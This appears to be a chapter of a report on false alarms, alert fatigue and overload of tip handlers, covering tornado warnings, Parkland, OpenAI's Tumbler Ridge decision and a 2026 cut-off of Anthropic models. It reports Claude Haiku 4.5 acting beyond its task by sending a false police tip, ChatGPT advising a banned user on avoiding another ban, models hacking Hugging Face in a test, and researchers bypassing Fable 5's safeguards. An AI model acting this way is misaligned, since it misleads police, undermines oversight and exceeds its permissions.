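The calculations so far treat a false alarm as a single cost, such as $20,000 for a needless suspension. The harm is greater if each false alarm also makes people respond worse to the next true warning. People who receive warnings may stop acting on them, which researchers call alert fatigue or the cry-wolf effect. Staff who check warnings may also become overloaded, getting so many that an urgent one sits unread. An AI developer could cause fatigue by sending hospitals too many alerts, and overload by sending too many tips to the police or to its own analysts.

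### Tornado warnings

Researchers often look for the cry-wolf effect in responses to tornado warnings, because about three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false, meaning that no tornado touches down in the named area while the warning is in force. The share of false warnings, called the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place, so researchers can check whether people fare worse where it is high.

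Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, studied US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004, holding constant other factors such as a tornado's strength. Where the share of warnings that were false alarms was one standard deviation higher, roughly the typical gap between an area and the average, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people and injured 14% to 32% more. They counted casualties, so they could not see whether the victims had ignored a warning. The higher toll may instead reflect that storms that are hard to forecast are also hard to escape.

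For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues telephoned households within a month of 17 tornadoes and false warnings between 2008 and 2010. They interviewed 804 people in the affected counties about what they had done, though only 11% of the households they tried took part. Their estimates imply that a false alarm ratio ten percentage points higher lowers the odds of taking any protective action by about 18%. If 70% of people would otherwise have acted, about 66% would at the higher ratio. The odds of taking shelter fall by nearly 40%, but they urged caution about this result.

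*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the false-alarm ratio in a person's county did not predict whether that person had acted on a warning, based on four online surveys of 4,162 adults in the south-eastern United States. The surveys were large enough to detect an effect as big as the one Trainor and colleagues found, which was an 18% fall in the odds of acting for every ten-point rise in the ratio. At 95% confidence, the largest fall consistent with the data is about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

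Part of the explanation may be where the respondents lived. In the counties that Lim and colleagues covered, the average false alarm ratio was about 87%, and some 30% of respondents lived where no warning in five years had been followed by a confirmed tornado. People used to false alarms may not care about a few more. The ratios were also unreliable because the average county had only 12 or 13 warnings in those years, and measurement errors tend to hide effects. Trainor and colleagues asked about the previous few weeks, while Lim's respondents had to remember a past tornado. The earlier interviews also took place before emergency alerts on mobile phones became common.

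It is also unclear how the ratio could affect people who do not know it. About 65% of Trainor's respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true ratio in most areas was above 50%. Lim's respondents guessed a ratio of 39% on average. Perhaps local broadcasters and employers take warnings less seriously where many prove false, and residents copy them, or the counties may differ in some unmeasured way. But an online survey by Ripberger and colleagues (2015) found that residents of areas with more false alarms did notice them and trusted the weather service less.

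Research on Japanese floods has not settled whether false alarms make people less likely to respond. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, found that municipalities with a higher false-alarm ratio suffered more deaths, injuries and property damage in the floods of 2018. But the 127 municipalities share only four ratios, one for each prefecture, calculated from the 2018 floods themselves rather than from earlier warnings. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, found that among 997 residents of Kyushu, people who thought warnings were often false were less likely to evacuate. Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, surveyed 419 residents of Chiba and found no significant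 effect of perceived false alarms on protective action.

Even if false alarms do wear down the response, reducing them can shorten the notice people get. As the US weather service concentrated on reducing false alarms, its average notice of a tornado fell from 15 minutes in 2011 to 8 in 2015, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter estimated that notice and false alarms affect casualties about equally, and concluded that forecasters could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. Lim and colleagues advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning.

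A developer should be careful about taking comfort from these studies. One tornado warning in four comes true, while in the earlier example only 1 in 112 tips that passed triage was real. Few people have lived with a warning system that is wrong that often and still requires a burdensome response.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

Warnings may lose their effect through repetition, even when they are true. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Ukrainian government helped develop a phone app that announced air raids. Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023), in *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, used location data from 17 million mobile devices to see how people moved in the minutes after more than 3,000 alerts. People moved quickly in March and April, but by the summer they moved much less.

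The researchers concluded that the response declined mainly because of fatigue from living under alarm. It fell further where people had spent more of the previous three weeks under alert. The decline doesn't seem to come from people switching to basements, since the phones' altitude showed less movement underground, or from people sheltering at home behind two walls, since those who were away from home also responded less. If false alarms had taught people to ignore the application, the decline should have been smaller where fewer alerts were false, but it was about the same. This test doesn't rule out that people everywhere learned that most strikes land somewhere else.

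They estimate that the alerts averted casualties equal to 35–45% of those that occurred. If people had kept responding as they did at first, 8–15% of the casualties in the period could have been avoided. So the alerts were worth sending even after people became less responsive.

The response also recovered when the government gave people a reason. Before some national holidays it announced that it had credible intelligence about Russian plans, and on those days people's response to the ordinary alerts was about 50% stronger. A developer that warns hospitals can likewise tell them what evidence it has, whether that is an account matching the group's name or only an email.

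Frequent warnings can also lead people to assume they are safe when no warning comes. Kotani and colleagues describe an experiment by Oikawa and Katada (2016) that compared frequent and rare evacuation advice. Frequent advice led more people to evacuate at first, but the effect faded, and people who were used to frequent advice tended to stay put when none came. A hospital that gets a warning every month might likewise assume that a weekend without one is safe.

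### The colour-coded terrorism alerts

The United States had a similar problem with its terrorism alerts. From 2002 the government rated the national threat level on a scale of five colours, from green to red. The level never fell below yellow, the middle of the scale. Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, raised it to orange at Christmas 2003, while the false warning about Air France flights was circulating. The level for air travel stayed at orange from August 2006 until the system ended.

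In 2009 a review panel reported that the public had little confidence in the system. Janet Napolitano, one of Ridge's successors, announced in January 2011 that the government would drop it because it gave people little information they could use. Each alert under its replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, has an end date.

Travellers who saw an orange alert every day for more than four years learned nothing new from it and had nothing different to do. The alert predicted nothing specific, so nobody could show that it was false, though the case is often described as crying wolf. The case supports issuing specific warnings that expire, but it is weak evidence about the effects of false alarms.

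### Hoax threats against Indian airlines

False threats can also wear down the people who must respond to them. Indian airlines received 13 hoax bomb threats in 2022, 71 in 2023 and 728 in 2024, according to NDTV's *Airlines received 69 hoax bomb so far this year 728 in 2024* (2025). Aviación al Día's *Indian airlines airports received 999 hoax bomb threats so far this year* (2024) reported that airlines and airports together had received 999 that year by 14 November, more than 500 of them in the last two weeks of October. The deputy aviation minister told parliament that none of the recent threats was real.

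The threats were easy to make. The Week's *2024 saw highest-ever hoax bomb threats against Indian aviation max through X* (2025) counted 611 on X, 281 by email and only 45 by telephone. Responding to them was expensive. Security agencies had to follow detailed procedures under international guidelines once a threat arrived, the aviation minister said, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indias airlines face uncertainties over fake bomb threats ahead key holidays*. The threats affected more than 600 flights. One Air India plane bound for Chicago landed at Iqaluit, in the Canadian Arctic. An analyst at the travel data company OAG called the cost to airlines significant. At the $50,000 per search assumed in the previous section, searching a plane after each of October's 500 threats would have cost $25 million in a fortnight.

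According to Onmanorama's *1,143 hoax bomb threats to flights in 2 yrs* (2024), every Indian airport has a Bomb Threat Assessment Committee that analyses threats and decides how to respond. In October 2024 the country's aviation security regulator changed the procedure for convening these committees because so many threats were arriving on social media. Meeting over every anonymous post would have left a committee little time for other work.

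Requiring stronger evidence before a full response makes sense when hundreds of threats in a row have been false, but an attacker can exploit it. Someone planning a bombing could first send hundreds of hoaxes, wait until the authorities stopped treating such messages as urgent, and then strike. The Indian case does not show whether this tactic would work, because no real threat arrived during the wave to test the new procedure.

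The wave passed, but airlines still received 69 hoax threats in 2025 up to 20 July, a pace of about 125 a year, which is well above the 2023 figure. A developer's plan should allow for a similar burst. If a single sender names thirty groups in thirty emails, the analyst should treat the emails as one warning.

### Millions of reports of child abuse

The largest example of overload involves reports that are mostly true. In the United States, online companies must report any child sexual abuse material they find on their services to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The centre passes the reports to the police. A company can be fined for failing to report but not for reporting too much, so companies report widely.

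The CyberTipline received about 36 million reports in 2023. The total fell to about 20.5 million in 2024, partly because the centre began letting companies combine reports about the same widely shared item. The centre counted about 29 million separate incidents in the 2024 reports, so the real decline was smaller.

Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory interviewed police officers and staff at the centre and at technology companies, and reported in 2024 that officers could not reliably tell which reports to investigate first. A report about a user who passed on a shocking picture in anger or as a bad joke can look the same as one about a user who is abusing a child at home, because many companies leave out details about the user or do not say whether the picture is widely shared. The police may also need a warrant to open a file if no employee of the company has looked at it.

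The Stanford researchers collected estimates that between 5% and 8% of reports in the United States led to an arrest. Those estimates do not measure how many urgent cases the police missed, since many reports could never have led to an arrest. The interviews are better evidence, because people in different parts of the system described the same difficulty. But nobody has counted the children officers would have reached sooner if they had had fewer reports to read.

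Unlike the airline hoaxes, most CyberTipline reports concern real material, so a better filter for false reports would remove only part of the load. The main difficulty is that there are many reports and they contain little information about how urgent they are. The base-rate arithmetic for tips doesn't help with urgency either, because it measures only how likely a tip is to be true.

### False tips from AI

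AI systems can add to the number of false alarms without anyone intending it. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's evaluations and internal use. In one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it probably took up little of the detectives' time. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called unacceptable.

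One tip that ended up in a spam folder did not overload anyone, but the case matters because an AI agent can fill in forms at any hour and at almost no cost, and its tips may not look like spam. An agent that made the same mistake a thousand times could send more tips in an afternoon than a small police force reads in a month. It could also make a false story seem corroborated by sending it to several organisations in different words. The police could filter tips more strictly, but they would then also discard some true ones from frightened people who write badly.

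To limit false alarms, developers should keep agents under test from reaching the reporting sites of the police and other emergency services. If an agent does send a false tip, the developer should tell the recipient within hours, while an officer can still drop the lead.

### Which danger has better evidence

The evidence for overload is better than the evidence for fatigue from false alarms, although the overload studies are less rigorous. Researchers have studied fatigue by counting casualties, interviewing residents and tracking phones, and have found effects ranging from large to none. The Ukrainian data support fatigue from repeated alarms more than fatigue from false ones. PreventionWeb reports that a laboratory experiment at the University of Washington found that false alarms made people less likely to follow weather warnings, but Lim and colleagues describe the effect as only moderate.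 The evidence for overload consists mainly of counts and interviews, but its findings agree, and the mechanism doesn't depend on a theory of how people think, because an officer cannot read two reports at once.

A developer therefore has little reason to withhold a well-founded warning from hospitals for fear that they will ignore the next one. It has more reason to limit what it sends to the police. OpenAI's 200 or so referrals in a quarter are too few to overwhelm them, but if every developer passed on each conversation that its software flagged, the police would soon have too many reports to sort, as with the CyberTipline. A useful referral would say whether a person has read the conversation, what supports the suspicion and how soon the harm might happen, so that an officer could sort it in a minute. The same applies inside the company, where one analyst has to deal with the Friday email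 alongside everything else that arrived that evening.

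## Why organisations miss warnings they already hold

After an attack, investigators often find that someone had a true warning and did too little about it. Sometimes the organisation had set its threshold for acting too high. In other cases the warning met the threshold, but staff closed it, sent it to the wrong desk or failed to connect it with something already in their files.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help with warnings that staff mishandle, and it can lead them to mishandle more. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of true warnings meet a company's threshold and staff handle 90% of those properly. The company then acts on 54% of true warnings. If it lowers the threshold so that 90% of true warnings qualify, but the caseload triples and the same staff handle only half the cases properly, it will act on 45%.

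### The Parkland tip

On 14 February 2018, a former student killed 17 people at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, Florida. The FBI had received two tips about him, which its deputy director described to a Senate committee a month later (*Statement of David Bowdich*, 2018).

In September 2017, a man in Mississippi emailed the FBI about a comment on his YouTube page in which a stranger wrote that he was going to be "a professional school shooter". The username was the gunman's real name. An agent and a local officer interviewed the sender and got a screenshot, and the agent searched FBI databases and public sources. The bureau decided it could not identify the commenter and closed the lead on 11 October.

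On 5 January 2018, a close friend of the gunman's family telephoned the FBI's national tip line. She said he had bought several weapons, wanted to kill people, was mutilating small animals and had threatened his mother with a rifle. She was afraid he would shoot up a school, and had already contacted the local police. The operator searched the FBI's databases, found the closed lead from Mississippi and consulted her supervisor. The FBI then closed the matter without sending it to any field office. The shooting took place 40 days after the call.

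The bureau soon admitted that its staff had not followed its rules. It said in a statement reproduced in ABC13's *FBI failed to investigate tip on school shooter* that they should have assessed the call as a potential threat to life and forwarded it to the Miami field office. The caller had not given a date or named a school, but the rules evidently required neither. The tip already met the existing threshold, so lowering it would not have prevented the failure.

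It is still unclear why the FBI closed the caller's tip. The operator and her supervisor gave differing accounts of their conversation, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2018). They may have been reassured that colleagues had already closed a lead about the same name. But the FBI had closed that lead because it could not identify the writer, without finding the threat to be false. The caller had now identified him. Two people with no apparent connection had reported the same man over a possible school shooting, which should have made the FBI more worried. Organisations can avoid this mistake by recording why they closed each case, so that nobody later assumes an unverified threat was found to be false.

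Overwork may have contributed. In 2017 the tip line handled about 765,000 calls and 735,000 emails with a little over 160 staff, or roughly 40 tips per person per working day, about 12 minutes each. PBS reported that Senator Dick Durbin raised the mismatch between workload and staffing at the hearing. However, the operator found time to search the files and talk to her supervisor, so haste cannot be the whole explanation.

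By the time of the hearing, the FBI had doubled the number of special agent supervisors who review tips taken by non-agent staff. Bowdich expected further changes after the internal review. Extra supervisors give each tip more attention, but the operator had already consulted a supervisor about this call. A rule that left less to judgement might have done more, for example by requiring staff to forward to a field office every call that names a person who has weapons and wants to kill, even if the supervisor doubts it.

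### OpenAI's decision in June 2025

By OpenAI's account, the Tumbler Ridge case was the reverse of Parkland, because the company's staff followed rules that did not call for a referral. Over several days in June 2025, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers examined it. About a dozen employees discussed the case and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. The managers decided against it, and the company banned the account.

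On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five pupils and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, wounded at least 25 people, and shot herself.

OpenAI told the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) about the account after hearing of the attack. According to the website Seekyoursounds, the provincial government complained that OpenAI had not mentioned its concerns about the shooter at a previously planned meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting.

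In June 2025, OpenAI referred users to the police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the company said it avoids enforcing its policies too zealously because an unannounced police visit can be distressing and reporting users raises privacy concerns.

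The test requires a risk to be imminent as well as credible, so someone who intends to kill but has not chosen a day may not meet it, however likely the attack. OpenAI reviewed the account eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, so the managers may have been right that nothing was imminent.

The lack of a deadline is a poor reason to stop, because it gives the company weeks to look further or ask the police what they know. Under OpenAI's test, that extra time was grounds for closing the case.

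The conversations may also have contained more of a plan than OpenAI's description suggests. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026), which draws on the user's ChatGPT history and three anonymous sources, reports that after the ban she told the chatbot she had named a famous shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, though she also claimed the scenario was not real. On that evidence, she had given a target and a means, and reviewers had to judge whether she was serious. She later attacked a school instead of the mall, so only a referral about her, and not a warning to the mall, could have protected the school.

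### The looser criteria

On 26 February 2026, 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary told the Canadian government that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible. Reviewers no longer expect a user to discuss the target, the means and the timing of an attack, because someone about to commit violence may not mention all three to a chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

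She also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. OpenAI kept the flexible criteria in the policy it published that April. But under that policy it still tells the police only about imminent and credible risks, so the change concerns what counts as evidence of imminence. OpenAI could still decide not to report a user who seems likely to attack at some point in the next year.

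O'Leary dated the work with experts on the criteria to "several months ago", which means it started before the attack. If OpenAI had also begun using the new criteria before the attack, it could have applied them to the accounts it had already banned for violence and might have found this one. A company that loosens its criteria should go back through recent cases that narrowly failed the old ones. This is a limited job, since reviewers have already read the conversations and the company only has to decide again. However, the records may be gone by the time the criteria change unless the company keeps them for this purpose.

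### What the lawsuits dispute

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. David Eby, then premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but grossly insufficient (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more at the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026).

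Plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that its investigators concluded in June 2025 that the user posed a credible threat to real people, and recommended telling the RCMP. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports their claim that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators. OpenAI denies the allegations.

Both sides could be partly right. The investigators may have found the threat credible, as the plaintiffs say, while the managers found that it was not imminent. If so, the threshold was too high, and the looser criteria are a suitable remedy. But if managers who were worried about publicity overruled a finding that met the company's test, looser criteria would change little, because the same managers could overrule the next finding.

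British Columbia filed its own suit against OpenAI on 21 September. The province is seeking damages and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to a Guardian report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The province's privacy commissioner is also investigating, and OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the commissioner's order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). In June, several US states opened a wider inquiry into possible harm to users, PBS reported.

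On 3 December, a US federal judge refused to keep the shooter's conversations sealed. She allowed only narrow redactions of tactical advice and guidance on making weapons, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The conversations should help outsiders judge how close the user had come to a plan by June 2025, but outsiders would need the company's internal messages to learn why the managers decided as they did.

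### What a ban can and cannot do

Banning the account did not reduce the danger, because the user did not need ChatGPT to shoot people. Suspending an account may prevent half the harm planned by hackers who depend on a model, but almost none of the harm planned by someone who can get a gun.

Banning a user can also leave the developer knowing less about them. If the user moves to another company's chatbot, the developer can no longer see what they write, and the new company has no record of their earlier conversations. Reviewers may also feel they have dealt with the case. But banning a violent user only settles whether to keep serving them, so the developer still needs to assess separately whether anyone is in danger.

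Mother Jones reports that the Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second ChatGPT account soon after OpenAI banned her and used it for eight months. She told the chatbot about the ban, and it gave her advice on avoiding another. She continued to discuss firearms, explosives and becoming a notorious killer, and on the day of the attack she asked about earlier school shootings. During those eight months OpenAI held further evidence about someone it had already judged dangerous enough to ban, but did not know that both accounts belonged to the same person. O'Leary wrote that the company's system for finding banned users who return had missed the second account, but OpenAI has not explained why.

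Since April, OpenAI has said that a ban may include closing the user's other accounts and taking steps to detect and stop new ones. If a banned user returns with a different email address and connection, the company could still compare the old and new conversations for similarities. When a new user mentions having lost an account over violent content, as this one did, the company has a clue that requires no technical matching.

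A developer could leave the account open instead of banning it, limit what the model will do for the user, and have a person read new conversations. The developer could then keep monitoring the user and might learn enough to justify a referral. But it would also be serving someone it feared, and reading private conversations for weeks on suspicion alone. If an attack followed, the company would have to explain why it had watched and waited. Banning the account and referring the user to the police at the same time avoids these problems, provided the police can take over the monitoring.

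Other organisations also held warning signs about the shooter. Roblox, the gaming platform, banned her account over a game that simulated a mass shooting. Local police knew that she was unstable and had been to the family's home after she started a fire, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). None of these facts proved that she planned an attack. But the police could have combined a referral from OpenAI with what they already knew, so they might have taken it more seriously than OpenAI took its own flag. US agencies similarly failed to connect the information they held before the attempted bombing of a flight to Detroit in 2009.

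The police could hardly have gone to OpenAI first, because they had no reason to think it had any relevant information. From July to December 2025, governments made only 10 emergency requests for user data, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one.

### Tips that came from outside

Victims and researchers have also told AI companies about misuse and been unhappy with the result. The most serious complaint comes from a woman in San Francisco who says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to stalk her. Her lawyers, Edelson PC, set out her account in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). She had not seen his conversations with ChatGPT, so they relied partly on emails he copied to her.

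According to the complaint, OpenAI's automated system closed the man's account on 28 August 2025 for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and the company upheld the decision the same day, saying it would consider no further appeals. The next day a member of the safety team decided the closure was a mistake, and the company restored the account with an apology.

On 13 November the woman wrote to OpenAI. She gave the man's name and email address, described him as her stalker and explained that he was using ChatGPT to write fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. She asked for a permanent ban. The next day a customer support employee replied that the report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that the company was reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more. The man began sending death threats, and police arrested him in January.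 Prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it was "first informed of the situation", according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The woman sued the next day. On 13 April a judge ordered the company to keep the account locked until a further hearing in May, without deciding who was right.

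If the complaint quotes the November reply accurately, OpenAI had the woman's warning for nearly five months before it acted. Both statements could still be sincere. She wrote to the safety team and to customer support, and only support answered, so the people who suspended the account in April may never have seen her email. That would be a fault in handling, much like the FBI's. Her tip was far better than the Friday email because it came from a named victim and identified the account. OpenAI also had reason to look harder, because its own system had flagged the same man in August. Even if the reviewer was right to restore the account then, the flag and the victim's report came from different sources and supported each other.

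Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, had a milder complaint. He had been tracking hackers he believes work for North Korea, who lured software developers with fake job offers and infected their computers. The group used AI to write malicious software and build websites for fake companies. Help Net Security's *With AI's help, North Korean hackers stumbled into a near-undetectable attack* reports 2,726 infected systems. Expel estimated that in three months the hackers took data from cryptocurrency wallets worth up to $12 million, though it could not confirm how much they actually stole.

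Expel told OpenAI and Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, that the group was using their products. *Inside Lazarus* (Hutchins, 2026) reproduces both replies in full. Cursor answered within one business day. It blocked the user and the internet addresses involved, and contacted other model providers. OpenAI replied that a small number of accounts had asked about subjects, such as recovering passwords, that also have legitimate uses. It said its models had refused or redirected the more openly malicious requests, and it had found no "novel capabilities" in the exchanges. It thanked Expel and encouraged others to report what they find.

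OpenAI did not say whether it had banned any of the accounts, according to WIRED's *AI Tools Are Helping Mediocre North Korean Hackers Steal Millions*. Hutchins raised the matter again in July, after OpenAI announced that its own models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* reports that Hutchins criticised the announcement as the work of a marketing team and wrote that he had had "a similar experience" when he reported the North Koreans.

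This is weak evidence that OpenAI mishandled the tip. Its reply shows that it found the accounts and examined their activity, and it may have banned them without saying so. Hutchins seems to be criticising how the company talks about its failures. But he and OpenAI also disagree about how much AI helped the hackers. OpenAI stressed that its models had given them nothing new, while Hutchins told WIRED that they lacked the skills to do the work without AI. Help that is routine for an expert can be a large gain for a beginner, so a company that looks only for novel capabilities will underrate groups like this one.

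These are two complaints among an unknown number of tips. People satisfied with a company's response have little reason to publicise it. OpenAI did act on an outside report in the SweetSpecter case. Outside information can also be very effective. According to Hutchins, Anthropic reported in 2025 that it already knew of several North Korean hackers when they registered for its model, and banned them before they could send a prompt.

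A company can make its mistakes easier to catch by telling informants what it did. Cursor told Expel that it had blocked the hackers, so Expel could have objected if the hackers had come back. The woman in San Francisco knew only that someone was reviewing her report. A company may need to protect the user's privacy, but it can at least confirm that the right team has read the tip, and give the informant a case number and somewhere to write if things get worse.

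### Hindsight

People who know how a case ended tend to see its warnings as clearer than they were. FBI deputy director Bowdich admitted the bureau's mistakes over the Parkland shooting but told senators he was not sure it could have stopped the attack even if it had done everything right, according to The Hill's *Deputy FBI director on Parkland shooting*. Agents could have interviewed the gunman, but he might have told them nothing.

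The same doubt applies to Tumbler Ridge, and the number of similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone is unknown. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write about violence because they are angry, curious or working on a novel. If reviewers saw thousands of such accounts and only one user went on to kill, the decision in June 2025 looks much more reasonable than it does when judged only by the deaths that followed.

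The threshold formula shows how likely an attack must be to justify a referral. Suppose a referral costs $5,000 in police time and distress to the user, and has a 50% chance of preventing a planned attack that would do $100 million of harm. Referring an account is then worthwhile if more than 1 in 10,000 such users would carry out an attack. All three figures are invented, and the cost is the least certain because some police visits go badly wrong.

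The small number of cases that OpenAI's leaders examined suggests that the true rate was higher than 1 in 10,000. Mother Jones, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a group of the leaders met in the summer of 2025 to examine about 10 cases. If the shooter's account was among them, and only 1 such case in 10,000 led to an attack, the chance that any of the 10 would do so was about 0.1%. The cases serious enough to reach the leaders were probably much more dangerous than that. Hindsight may bias this reasoning, however, since people looked at OpenAI's cases only because one of them had ended in a massacre. If a hundred such groups of cases had come up across the industry, the chance of at least one attack would have been about 10% even at the low rate.

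Critics also object to referrals altogether. Futurism asked how OpenAI would stop a hoaxer from posing as someone else and typing threats into ChatGPT to get the police to raid that person's home, a form of swatting. Reviewers can make this harder by checking the account's history before they refer it, since months of ordinary use are hard to fake. They can also tell the police how sure they are of the user's identity, so that officers know what they still need to check before going to the home.

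Companies could use their own records to estimate how often a banned user goes on to attack someone. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but outsiders do not know how many accounts its reviewers considered and did not refer, or what became of either group. The company could ask the police about a sample of the users it did not refer, but that would mean giving them the names of people it had decided not to report. It could instead compare its list of banned accounts with the names of people charged with serious violence, which are often public. OpenAI found the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account in a similar way, by searching after her name became public. Regular searches would miss people who used false names, but they would give a first estimate.

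## What an immediate cut-off for every user costs

In June 2026 the US government responded within a day to a warning about Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and everyone who used them lost access. Critics said the government had done too much, whereas OpenAI's critics say it did too little with a warning about one user. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

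### From release to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 is for the public and normally passes requests connected with hacking to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offers it only to trusted organisations, which use it to find and repair weaknesses in software. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access to Mythos by early June (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

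SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, had already lost its access to Mythos. US officials were worried about its alleged ties to China, and the White House asked Anthropic to cut it off. Anthropic did so at once, according to WIRED reporting relayed in The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*. SK Telecom denied the ties. Tom's Hardware notes that the company earned only about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there, although affiliates of its parent group have extensive Chinese interests.

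Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon told officials on Thursday evening that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and that at least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details.

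The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a message every minute, and the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the order arrived.

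On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations, more than 100 according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after about 18 days offline. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported that the department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments.

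### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model". According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026), Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then issued the order "reluctantly". Sacks argued that the flaw mattered because only the safeguards separate the consumer model from the full hacking abilities of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the administration would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access.

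Anthropic replied on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It called the weakness narrow and the evidence merely verbal, and said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor software flaws, all already publicly known. Anthropic later reproduced the researchers' one demonstration of an attack with eight other models, including Kimi K2.7, which a Chinese company makes, so Chinese hackers would have gained nothing from that particular result.

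Reporters at Bloomberg and Reuters saw the order, and a US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic accepts that Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard. Nobody has published a record of the calls, so the claim that Amodei refused to fix the flaw rests on Sacks's word. Nolan relays a Politico report that Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was narrow, which fits with a refusal to withdraw the model. Anthropic did not address Sacks's claim in either of its June statements.

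It is also unclear what the government knew. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions in his letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report. But Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that he cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Both reports could be correct if he named a danger but gave no evidence for it.

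In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments are the job of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI has since tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If that is right, CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is very unlikely to have been the reason for the order.

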